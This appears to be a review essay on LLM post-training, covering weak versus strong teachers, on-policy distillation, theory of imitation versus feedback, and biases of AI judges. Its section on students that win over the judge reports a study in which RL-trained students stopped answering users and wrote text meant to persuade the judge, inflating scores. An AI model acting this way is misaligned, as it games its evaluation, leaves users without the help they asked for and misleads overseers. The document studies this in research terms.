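Training on predictable text did not reliably help either. The student found a set of 459 solutions from a 27B model easiest to predict, but imitating them left its score practically unchanged. Even the Flash demonstrations did not raise the student's average, which had been 7.10 before training, though the best of its five attempts at each problem improved. This student was a finished model with working habits that imitation could damage. Sharma and colleagues trained base models, which had far fewer such habits, and this may be one reason their students gained so much from a stronger teacher.

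### Mistral's teachers before and after pretraining

*Ministral 3* reports that the best teacher depended on the stage of training. During pretraining, the 14B student learned more from Mistral Small 3.1, a 24B model, than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, even without counting the extra compute the larger teacher needed. In post-training, the student benefited more from the stronger model.

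The student's limited capacity could explain the pretraining result. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments in which the student's size and training budget were fixed. Improving the teacher at first made the student better, then made it worse. A larger budget changed which teacher was best. The student's similarity to Mistral Small 3.1 may also have contributed, since Mistral's engineers had made the 14B student by cutting parts out of that model. This similarity cannot have been decisive, because the student had the same origin in post-training, where Medium 3 was the better teacher.

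*Ministral 3* also compares two versions of Medium 3 as the teacher for SFT, one from before its own preference training and one from after. The preference-trained version was always a substantially better teacher, and its students kept their lead after their own preference training. If feedback made up fully for weaker demonstrations, that lead should have disappeared. The paper gives no figures, so the size of the lasting benefit is unknown.

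### One strong model in both roles

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by having one strong model supply both the targets and the judgement. The student first answers a prompt. The strong model then reads the answer and computes, at every position, the probability that it would have written the same token there. It writes nothing itself. The training program compares this probability with the student's own:

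$$d_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$y_t$ is the student's token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is everything the student wrote before it, and $\pi_T$ is the strong model. A training step makes the token more likely if $d_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the student then writes new answers. Suppose the student has written "rinse the stain with" and continues with "hot", to which it gave a probability of 50%. If the strong model gives "hot" a probability of 2%, $d_t$ is −3.2 and the step sharply lowers the student's probability for that word. If the student had instead written "cold", to which it gave 30% and the strong model gave 90%, $d_t$ would have been +1.1.

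A 200-token answer therefore receives 200 scores instead of one, and each score applies to a token the student itself wrote. The average of $-d_t$ over the student's writing is the student's KL divergence from the strong model, so training moves the student toward that model. Papers on the method call the strong model a teacher, although it also grades the student's work, as a critic does.

In the simplest version, lowering the probability of "hot" raises other words mainly in proportion to how likely the student already was to write them. As Song and Zheng point out, a good word that the student almost never writes therefore gets little direct help. Versions that compare all possible next tokens avoid this problem but take more compute. Developers usually begin with ordinary SFT, which can make new tokens likely, but if they take the demonstrations from an old dataset, this step can reintroduce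 a weak teacher.

On-policy distillation can take much less compute than further imitation. Thinking Machines started with a student that had imitated answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. With on-policy distillation, it reached 70% after about 77,000 prompts. They extrapolate that imitation would have needed about two million prompts in all, and nine to thirty times as much compute as distillation. They planned to use Qwen3-32B as the strong model but switched to Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student's base model, because it worked slightly better.

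The method can also prepare a student better for the next stage of training. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways, with Qwen3-32B as the strong model. They then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning, in which answers were checked automatically.

| Preparation | Average on eight benchmarks before reinforcement learning | Average after it |
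|---|---|---|
| None | 36.48 | 51.90 |
| Imitation of the strong model's answers | 37.75 | 47.48 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 |

The student trained by imitation did best of the three before reinforcement learning and worst afterwards. Dong and colleagues suggest that imitation made the student too sure of single continuations, leaving fewer alternatives for the reward to strengthen. In a separate experiment with models that also read images, they used the strong model's full probabilities as targets and changed only the source of the text. Text written by the student gave better results both before and after reinforcement learning. This supports the older argument that a student needs correction in the situations its own actions lead to.

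### A strong model that is too far away

A stronger scoring model can make the student worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5B model that reinforcement learning had improved and distilled a 7B model from the same family into it. The 7B model scored slightly higher than the student, yet the student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier checkpoint as the scoring model had almost the same effect. The method had transferred a way of reasoning that the 7B model and the earlier checkpoint shared, but not the 7B model's higher scores.

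Ma found a similar pattern when swapping the scoring model. One candidate in each subject was a copy of the student that reinforcement learning had already improved.

| Subject and student's starting score | Scoring model | Scoring model's own score | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 7.10 points | The student's improved copy | 14.65 | 13.55 |
| Code, 7.10 points | Qwen3.8 27B | 30.42 | 3.68 |
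| Code, 7.10 points | Qwen3.8 Flash | 34.99 | 3.24 |
| Mathematics, 47.4% | The student's improved copy | 57.0% | 55.2% |
| Mathematics, 47.4% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 77.4% | 48.2% |

In both subjects, the improved copy assigned the highest probability to the student's reasoning. This does not prove that closeness to the student caused the success, because both successful models were also derived from the student, and the mathematics model had been trained on the problems used for distillation. The result also has limited practical use, because making the improved coding model took about twenty times as much training text as distilling from it, and the student still performed slightly worse than a model its developer already had.

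One proposed remedy is to have the student imitate the strong model before the strong model scores it. Li and colleagues fixed failing runs this way. In Ma's experiments, however, after a base model had imitated solutions mostly from Flash and the 27B model, Flash assigned a lower probability to its reasoning than before, and distillation from Flash then lowered its score. The Qwen, MiMo and GLM developers all use on-policy distillation in their released models, so these failures can be avoided, but not just by choosing the highest-scoring model as the teacher.

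### A chosen teacher or an inherited one

Using a weaker teacher is justified when a trial shows that the student learns more from it. This is most likely when the student is small, when it already has good habits that training could undo, or when the stronger model skips steps that the student needs to see. A weak teacher can also be good enough when it supplies only an outline or a format and the correct content comes from elsewhere.

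The weaker teachers that won these comparisons were capable, recent models that researchers picked out by testing, so the results don't justify keeping GPT-3.5 demonstrations just because they are easy to download. GPT-4 came last in the 2024 comparison, which also shows how quickly a leading model's answers can fall behind.

To find out which case applies, a developer can have a current model answer a few thousand of the old prompts and train one student on each set of answers. The developer should compare the students after the feedback stage, because Dong and colleagues' results show that the ranking can reverse during that stage.

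A weaker teacher's success in an experiment that changes only the teacher does not by itself justify using a much stronger critic. The studies in which weaker models wrote the better demonstrations had no critic, so they did not test whether a model whose answers are too far from the student's own for the student to imitate can still give useful preference labels. It might, at least when the student wrote both of the answers being compared and so can produce either one.

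## What theory says about imitating a strong model and being graded by it

A perfect critic can still produce a worse student than good demonstrations would, because it can only rank the answers it receives. When the student writes those answers, the best of them may be worse than what a strong teacher would have written. A few simple mathematical models show how much this matters and when grading still produces the better student.

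### What feedback does to the student's probabilities

Written out for a single prompt, the objective of the second stage is to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\,r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}\right]$$

The solution on which *Direct Preference Optimization* builds its loss multiplies each SFT probability by exp(*r*/β) and divides by the total, *Z*:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

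Solving this for *r*(*y*) and putting the result into the first expression turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the student. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the best possible student. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence.

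Because the formula multiplies the old probabilities, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, however highly the critic would have scored it. SFT doesn't have this limit, because with unlimited demonstrations and a student flexible enough to fit them, the SFT loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, whatever the old probabilities were.

### Four answers

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the critic's scores equal those values. The student usually writes the worst answer, which the teacher never writes. The last column starts from a slightly different student, which writes the four answers 61%, 30%, 9% and 0% of the time.

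| Value of answer | Student at first | Teacher | Feedback, β = 1 | Feedback, β = 0.3 | Feedback, β = 0.3, best answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 26.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 35.7% | 2.8% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 29.2% | 23.6% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 1% | 40% | 8.8% | 73.4% | 0% |
| Average value | 0.51 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 2.70 | 1.88 |

At β = 1, perfect feedback more than doubles the student's average but leaves it far below the 2.30 that perfect imitation would give. At β = 0.3, feedback gives the higher average, because the teacher writes the best answer only 40% of the time and a graded student can learn to write it more often. The two methods tie at a β of about 0.42. The student that never writes the best answer cannot reach 2.30 through feedback at any β, because its average can approach 2 but not exceed it.

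A real language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so an exact zero never occurs. That makes little practical difference. If the student wrote the best answer once in a million attempts, feedback at β = 0.3 would raise its share to only about 0.03%. The critic would probably never see it either, even in tens of thousands of samples. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore work with "accessible support", meaning the behaviors a model can actually produce within a limited budget of attempts and training. They also derive from the formula when a rare answer *a* overtakes a common answer *b*:

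$$\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta} > \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)}$$

In the example, the best answer starts out one-ninth as likely as the second-best but scores one point higher, so it becomes the most likely answer once β falls below about 0.46. A small change in β can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability.

A very small β would always favor feedback if the critic were perfect, but it also magnifies the critic's errors. If the critic mistakenly gave 3.5 to the answer worth 1, the student at β = 0.3 would write that answer 99% of the time, and its answers would average 1.01 instead of 2.70.

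### How often the student finds a good answer

The share of good answers in the student's own writing has a formal measure. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define *response coverage* as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best answers to prompt *x*. It is the number of attempts the model needs, on average, to produce a best answer, so lower is better. The student in the example has a coverage of 100 and the teacher 2.5. Coverage also determines how well a developer can do without any training, by sampling *N* answers and keeping the one the critic scores highest. With this student, 100 samples contain the best answer 63% of the time and 300 samples contain it 95% of the time.

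Good coverage at the start may not last. The formula for π* describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but real training gets there in steps, and good answers can become rarer along the way. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, a step toward higher reward changes an answer's parameter in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\,\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the student's current average. Suppose training has brought the four probabilities to 5%, 40%, 54% and 1%, with an average of 1.51. The second-best answer gets a push of 0.54 × 0.49, or 0.26, and the best only 0.01 × 1.49, or 0.015, because the student so seldom writes it. After one step with a learning rate of 1 and no penalty, the average has risen to 1.62, but the best answer has slipped from 1% to 0.93%.

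Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse* and prove that it can be severe. In their example, the student starts with a coverage of 6 or better, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare while the reward rises steadily, and training then stalls for an exponentially long time. A penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow much improvement is too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare.

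Their remedy is to reset the reference model regularly, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the student. The student can then change a lot over several rounds, even with a strong penalty in each. In the four-answer example, three perfect rounds at β = 1 multiply the original probabilities by exp(3*r*) and raise the average to 2.60, compared with 1.20 after a single round. Resetting still does not add answers that the student never writes.

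The proof covers one constructed problem, so we can't infer from it how often collapse happens in language models. But it could explain why Dong and colleagues' student did best after imitation and then worst after reinforcement learning. If imitation had made the student's answers more uniform, some good ones could have become too rare to be sampled and rewarded.

### Sharma and colleagues' bandit

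Sharma and colleagues illustrate their own results with a similar model, a *bandit* problem, in which a learner chooses among actions and each choice earns a reward. Their problem has 100 actions, ranked by true reward. The teacher's choices center on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. For the other copy, a critic with access to the true rewards labels 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions. The researchers fit a reward model to those labels and compute the resulting student directly from the formula for π*, with β = 0.1.

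The graded student improves but stays well below the imitating one, because its pairs contain almost no top-ranked actions for the critic to reward. Sharma and colleagues conclude that feedback could outperform imitation if the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile. Feedback would then have a further advantage, since a small β concentrates the student on its best actions, while imitation also copies the teacher's poorer ones. The size of that advantage depends on the test, because one terrible answer can greatly lower an average score but counts as only one loss in a win rate.

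The bandit fits their runs with GPT-3.5 as the teacher. In those runs, GPT-4 chose between answers that were mostly worse than its own, and imitating GPT-4 worked at least as well as training on its choices. The Mistral 7B experiment on a personal writing style also agrees with the theory, since labels did little until demonstrations had brought the student's answers near the target.

The bandit model does not explain why feedback added almost nothing when GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, because every pair then contained a strong answer. The close resemblance between SFT and DPO on such pairs is a better explanation. Swapping Llama 7B and Mistral 7B also gives the bandit model little support, because the results hardly changed with which student had written the answers.

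### When grading beats copying

A theorem about mathematical reasoning favors feedback over imitation. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares a student that imitates *n* correct solutions from an expert with one that receives correctness labels on *n* of its own solutions. Each solution has a budget of *H* tokens and earns a point for every token left when it reaches the right answer, so quicker solutions score higher.

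In the worst case, the imitating student falls short of the best available expert by at least about *H*/√*n* points, while the graded student falls short by at most about *H*/*n*. With *n* = 10,000 solutions and a budget of *H* = 10,000 tokens, the shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point, ignoring constants. Feedback has this advantage provided that the student's solutions vary in quality and the student has a fair chance of writing one somewhat better than its own average. Variety hurts the imitating student, which has to reproduce slow solutions along with fast ones, but helps the graded student, which can learn to prefer the fast ones.

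The theorem does not contradict the bandit example, because it limits how far the expert may be from the student. Its distance measure is infinite if the expert writes anything the student never would, which excludes the teacher in the last column of the four-answer table. The theorem therefore applies to a choice between feedback and a teacher somewhat like the student, whereas the bandit's teacher is far ahead. Setlur and colleagues found the predicted pattern with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters in mathematics, where a checker can establish whether an answer is correct. A critic comparing two chat replies cannot judge them with that certainty.

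*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares training a student directly on a critic's labels with fitting a reward model to those labels and then using reinforcement learning. It proves that both methods produce the same student if training is exact and the reward model and the student can represent the same set of preferences. A reward model adds no information to the labels it was fitted to, and can lose some. Yet reinforcement learning often does better in practice. The explanation best supported by the paper's tests is that recognizing a good answer can be simpler than writing one, so the labels are enough to learn a simple reward model, and the student then searches only for behavior that the reward model scores highly. If so, the reinforcement learning stage is most useful where checking an answer is much easier than writing one.

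Imitation also has a weakness that the four-answer table doesn't show, because the table treats each answer as a single choice. A student writes its answers token by token and may be unable to finish an answer that starts the way the teacher's would. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a proof that moving the student's next step closer to the teacher's does not necessarily raise the student's reward. Suppose a mathematics problem allows a clever shortcut, from which the teacher succeeds 90% of the time and the student 20%, and a slower method, from which they succeed 80% and 50% of the time. The teacher prefers the shortcut, so a student that copies only this choice does worse than it would with the slower method. This matches the terminal experiments of Yang and colleagues, whose students learned least from the strongest solver.

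### An accurate critic with flat scores

A student can learn very slowly even from a critic that ranks every answer correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low *reward variance*, the spread of a reward model's scores over the answers a particular student tends to write. (The "teacher" in their title is the reward model, which is the critic here.) If the student's usual answers all score about the same, the gap between each answer's score and the average, $r(y)-\bar r$, is close to zero, and training barely changes the student. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold.

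Suppose the critic scores the four answers 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 3 for the student that never writes the best answer. The ranking is perfect, but nearly all of the spread lies between the best answer and the rest. At β = 0.3, the student's average value rises from 0.48 to 0.49, while evenly spaced scores would have raised it to 1.88. Stretching the whole scale would not fix this well, because the top score would grow too. A student that often wrote the best answer would learn quickly from the same critic, so a critic's usefulness depends on the student as well as on the critic's accuracy.

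Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with seven reward signals. One was a high-quality reward model that stood in for the true reward, and another kept its exact ranking but squeezed the scores together. The other five were ordinary reward models trained on different mixtures of the student's answers and other models' answers. The student improved much more slowly with the squeezed signal than with less accurate reward models. After one pass over the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the student's answers. There were only seven signals, and one was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, a student can learn to exploit an inaccurate reward model's errors and lose true reward.

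The same experiments are relevant to the disappointing PPO runs of Sharma and colleagues, whose reward model was not trained to rank the student's answers against each other. In Razin and colleagues' tests, a reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 58.7% of pairs of the student's answers correctly, compared with 66.0% for one trained on the student's own answers, and had half the reward variance. In the PPO runs, the training reward rose but the win rate did not. This suggests inaccurate scores more than low variance, which alone would have kept the training reward nearly flat.

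### How two poor sources can point the right way

So far, the best answer available has limited what feedback can do. But Geng and colleagues improved a student using pairs in which neither answer was better than the student's own work. This can work because a real student produces all its answers with the same parameters, so training it to prefer one mediocre answer over another can also make better answers with the same merits more likely.

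The theorem concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier that answers yes or no. Each input is a list of *d* random numbers, and the correct answer depends on which side of a flat boundary the input falls. The correct answers are determined by a direction θ*, perpendicular to the boundary, and each model is also represented by a direction. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and θ*. An angle of 90° gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while 72° gives 60%, 54° gives 70% and 36° gives 80%.

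Two response generators, θ_c and θ_r, label every input, and the student trains to make the first one's label more likely and the second one's less likely. (The paper calls both of them teachers.) Where they agree, the two pushes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

With accuracies of 70% and 60%, the generators' components along the truth are 0.59 and 0.31. Their difference has a component of +0.28, so it points partly toward the truth even if the student is already better than both. The rest of the difference consists of errors. With α for the cosine of each model's angle to θ*, and α₀ for the student's, the theorem requires

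$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

where each *e* is the part of a model's direction that has nothing to do with the truth. The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the generators and shrinks as the student improves. The right side is large when the chosen generator shares more of the student's own mistakes than the rejected one does. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so such overlap is usually small. For an 80% student and generators at 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs satisfy the condition once *d* exceeds 2,000.

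The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If the two generators' errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Training has to stop near that point, because with further training the student ends up pointing along the difference itself, which is only 57% accurate. Briefly imitating the 70% generator would do better, peaking at 81.8%. Random errors therefore cannot explain why preference training helped Geng and colleagues' student when imitating weak models harmed it.

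The student might do better if the two generators share errors. When both err in the same direction, subtraction removes most of the error, and the student's peak rises to 87%. Models from one family, with similar training data, plausibly share many mistakes, which would make a small model and a smaller sibling a good choice. Nobody has measured this overlap in language models, so this remains a conjecture.

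Curci and colleagues found that habits the two models do not share are a danger. They add that such a difference can mislead even when it disappears in the overall statistics. For example, one model might use a certain format more often in mathematics and less often in essays, and a student could learn each shortcut separately. Drawing pairs from many models weakens the shortcuts, because the model with a given habit is then sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected.

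The experiments confirm the theorem's main prediction, that a wider quality gap brings a larger gain, but only up to a point. The logistic model doesn't predict the leveling-off that Geng and colleagues found, or the harm from preferring Qwen 72B's answers to those of 32B and 14B models. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) also found that preferring a 7B search model's answers to those of its 3B version lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions. Across the model pairs in that study, checking against the correct answers could not separate the chosen response from the rejected one in more than three quarters of cases, mostly because both were wrong.

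That figure points to a gap in the theory. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) notes that the average difference between two models is not the difference within any one pair, and that pairs from the same two models can vary enormously. The logistic model leaves out this variation because it treats a pair as just two yes-or-no labels. It also has no reference model, and its loss, which is simpler than DPO's, pushes the student equally hard however far it has already moved.

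### Which demonstrations?

Li and Liu argue that any comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning is ill-defined unless it specifies where the demonstrations come from. The SFT loss only makes the student more likely to write whatever texts it is trained on. Those texts could come from people, a stronger model, a search program, or the student's own best attempts, as chosen by a critic.

In the four-answer example, SFT on unselected samples from the student leaves its average at 0.51. If the student writes four answers at a time and a perfect critic keeps the best, SFT on the selected answers raises the average to 1.25, slightly more than feedback gives at β = 1. SFT on the teacher's answers raises it to 2.30. All three cases use the same training method, but the second already includes a critic's judgment.

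By this standard, Sharma and colleagues' comparison is well defined, because they named GPT-4 as the source of both the demonstrations and the feedback. Their result concerns a teacher much stronger than its students. It does not predict what happens when the only demonstrations come from a model no better than the student, as in Geng and colleagues' experiments, or when the student already writes some answers as good as the teacher's and only needs to learn which ones they are.

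## Whether AI judges can measure the gain

Unlike an action in a bandit problem, a chat answer has no true reward, so most estimates of what feedback adds are win rates judged by another language model, often the same one that served as the critic. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 as both critic and judge, and so did the Zephyr team for its reported MT-Bench scores.

### How a win rate can mislead

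A student can learn a critic's biases along with its standards. Suppose the critic slightly prefers answers that end with an offer of further help. Training on its labels makes the student end more answers that way. If the same critic then grades the trained student, the win rate rises even though the answers are no more useful.

Judges also tend to favor their own writing. This is hard to measure, because a judge's own answer may really be the best one. *Beyond the Surface* handles the problem by comparing a judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality, a method its authors proposed in 2025. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, keep the answer fixed and change the judge:

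$$D = \bar r_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

Here $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank a model gives its own answer, and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank the other judges give the same answer. If the others place it fifth and its author places it third, *D* is 2. Eight current models answered 620 questions from physicians and then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each. On average, they ranked their own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the gap only slightly. Physicians have not finished grading the answers, so it is still unclear whether the author or the other seven judges ranked the answer more accurately.

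Judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than the other judges did, even though no judge saw its own answers. Much of this preference seems to come from familiarity, since it shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how predictable each judge found the text. This matters here because SFT trains a student to write text its teacher would find predictable.

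No standard correction exists for judges' bias toward their own outputs, because its direction varies by judge. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference from −38% to +90%, and in *Play Favorites* (2025) Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

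Length and style can matter as much as authorship. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, although some of the longer answers may have deserved it. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues altered one model's answers and measured how far its score fell. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%, although the instructions for both rewrites were to leave the factual claims alone.

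### Preference leakage

A judge's preference for its own text would distort few training experiments if it applied only to text the judge had written. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether it extends to text from students that imitated the judge. They distinguish three cases: the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, they belong to the same family, or one inherits from the other, for example by training on its outputs.

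GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They compared the trained copies head to head on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, with GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama each serving as judge.

The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets with its own teacher as judge to the one it gets with the rival's teacher as judge. For each student, it takes the percentage by which the first exceeds the average of the two, then averages this over both students. If two students are equally good, and each judge gives its own student 60% and the other 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%. In this balanced case, a score of *P* means that a judge gives its own student a win rate of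 (1 + *P*)/2. The last column below uses this formula. All rows compare Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between judge and training data | Leakage score | Win rate of an equally good student |
|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the demonstrations | 23.6% | 61.8% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, same prompts | 19.3% | 59.7% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, new prompts | 22.3% | 61.2% |
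| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% | 54.5% |
| A more distant relative of the judge wrote them | 2.8% | 51.4% |
| Judge supplied only preference labels, for DPO | 5.2% | 52.6% |

In the inheritance rows, a preference for GPT-4o's style persisted even after passing through an intermediate model. This makes it harder to find a neutral evaluator, since many open datasets contain such second-hand text.

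Leakage was worse for the smallest students and on subjective questions, and it grew steadily with the share of training data that came from the judge. Much of the leakage comes from style. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT–Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. The judges could not recognize their own students' answers when asked, but a small trained classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

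Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage against each other, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. The two judges could still be unfair, because if both prefer the same style, they will agree about which student is better, and the score will be near zero however strong that preference is.

### GPT-4 as teacher against GPT-4 as critic

When GPT-4 is also the evaluator, it inflates the scores of models trained with GPT-4 as either teacher or critic. Sharma and colleagues expected the inflation to be larger when GPT-4 was the critic, but the leakage results suggest it is larger when GPT-4 is the teacher.

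| Source of error | Student that imitates GPT-4 | Student trained on GPT-4's labels | Likely to favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the critic's tastes | Indirectly, through GPT-4's text | Directly, through its verdicts | Feedback |
| Familiar style | Copies GPT-4's wording and format | Copies mostly GPT-3.5's | Demonstrations |
| Length and formatting | As long as GPT-4's answers | Longer if the critic prefers longer answers | Whichever student writes more |

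The 5.2% for DPO measures the student's whole advantage under its own judge, so it includes any preferences the student learned from the labels. It is still less than a quarter of the figure for SFT. With a fixed set of preference pairs, then, a judge seems to favor students trained to copy its text more than students trained on its choices.

The difference in leakage between SFT and DPO is large enough to account for imitation's advantage. Mistral 7B had a win rate of about 77% after imitating GPT-4, and 71% after training on GPT-3.5's demonstrations and then GPT-4's feedback. On AlpacaEval 2, Li and colleagues found leakage of 18.4% for SFT and 2.7% for DPO, which correspond to bonuses of about 0.37 and 0.05 in the Bradley–Terry model's hidden score. Subtracting these bonuses leaves both win rates at about 70%.

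This calculation is rough because it uses figures from other models and a different opponent, and figures from the GPT–Llama pair would have given almost no correction. It shows that leakage could explain the six points, not that it does. The runs with Claude don't help settle this, because Claude also graded its own students. Having Claude grade GPT-4's students and GPT-4 grade Claude's would have been an easy check.

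Two other results from the same experiments depend less on the choice of judge. Feedback from GPT-4 raised Mistral 7B's hidden score by 0.63 over imitating GPT-3.5, and even the higher DPO leakage on Arena-Hard is only about 0.15, so most of that gain should remain under a different judge. The other result is that feedback adds little after GPT-4's demonstrations. Both students in that comparison trained on a great deal of GPT-4's text, so the bonuses should largely cancel.

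### Students that learn to win over the judge

Reinforcement learning gives a student many more chances to learn what a judge overrates than DPO on fixed pairs does, because the judge scores new answers at every step. The March 2026 study *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* measured the consequences by separating the critic from the evaluator.

The researchers treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the true quality of an answer. They used about 164,000 of its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 models as critics. Some critics gave a score immediately. Others were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. On held-out answers, the two types agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14B critic without reasoning scored 87.8, while 4B and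 8B critics with reasoning scored 85.9 and 89.3.

Three students, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, then trained against these critics for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold-standard judge scored them on 1,000 new prompts. With critics that did not reason, most students eventually came close to their critic's maximum score, while the gold-standard score rose and then fell. Larger critics delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either. With the reasoning critics, both scores kept rising.

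That was not a real improvement, although a separate evaluator seemed to confirm it. The researchers inspected 100 of the Llama student's answers. In every one, the student had stopped doing what the user asked and was writing text designed to persuade a judge that it deserved a high score. Adding warnings to the gold-standard judge's instructions did not stop this.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them singly. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard V2, the 8B student scored 89.6%, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A student trained with a pairwise critic scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. These scores are already corrected for style. GPT-4.1 was not a wholly unrelated judge, because it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b. The two Qwen students did not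 do as well on the benchmark.

The deception seems to have worked because the critic and the evaluator were similar. When the reasoning critics had not imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning, their students got high scores only from the critics themselves. An evaluator that misses the same errors as the critic can therefore give higher scores to a student that has not improved.

### The gain under other measures

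Lee and colleagues showed with PaLM 2 summaries that some of the gain from feedback remains when people do the judging. But their demonstrations came from Reddit users, so we can infer little from the result about a GPT-3.5 teacher.

Cui and colleagues tested a pairing closer to the usual one. Their student, UltraLM-13B, had learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers in UltraChat. They trained it further by PPO, using a reward model fitted to GPT-4's scores and some human preference data. With GPT-4 as evaluator, the student's average win rate rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. On 266 comparisons that three people also judged, the finished student won 67.3% according to GPT-4, 76.1% according to Claude 3 Sonnet and 64.3% according to the human majority.

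The close match between GPT-4 and people hides large disagreements on the separate test sets:

| Test set | Before feedback, GPT-4 judging | After feedback, GPT-4 judging | After feedback, GPT-4 on the shared sample | After feedback, people on the shared sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 80.7% | 86.3% | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 39.9% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 38.2% | 64.9% | 61.0% | 46.3% |

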